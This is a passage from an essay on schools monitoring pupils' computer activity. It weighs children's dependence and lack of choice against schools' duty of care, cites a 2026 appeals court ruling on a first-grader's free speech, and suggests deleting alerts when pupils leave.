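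Some differences between children and adults are reasons to monitor children, and others are reasons not to. Schools have a duty to protect children, so a pupil's search for a lethal dose gives a school a reason to intervene that an employer would rarely have. But children usually can't choose another school, and many have no computer besides the school's. Low-paid workers may have little choice either, but they can join a union or hire a lawyer in their own name. A child depends on her parents to object for her, but she may have good reason to hide from them what an alert reveals.

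Courts also allow schools more control over children than the state has over adults, within limits. In 2026 a federal appeals court ruled in the case of a first-grader whose school had disciplined her over a drawing. It held that a young child's age gives a school more discretion but does not remove her free-speech rights, according to the law firm LCW.

Children say things they don't mean and grow out of them, which is a reason to delete the alerts about them. A school could delete the alerts when a pupil leaves and keep only the anonymous counts it needs for audits. It would then have less evidence if a former pupil sued, so it should keep the file in any case still in dispute.
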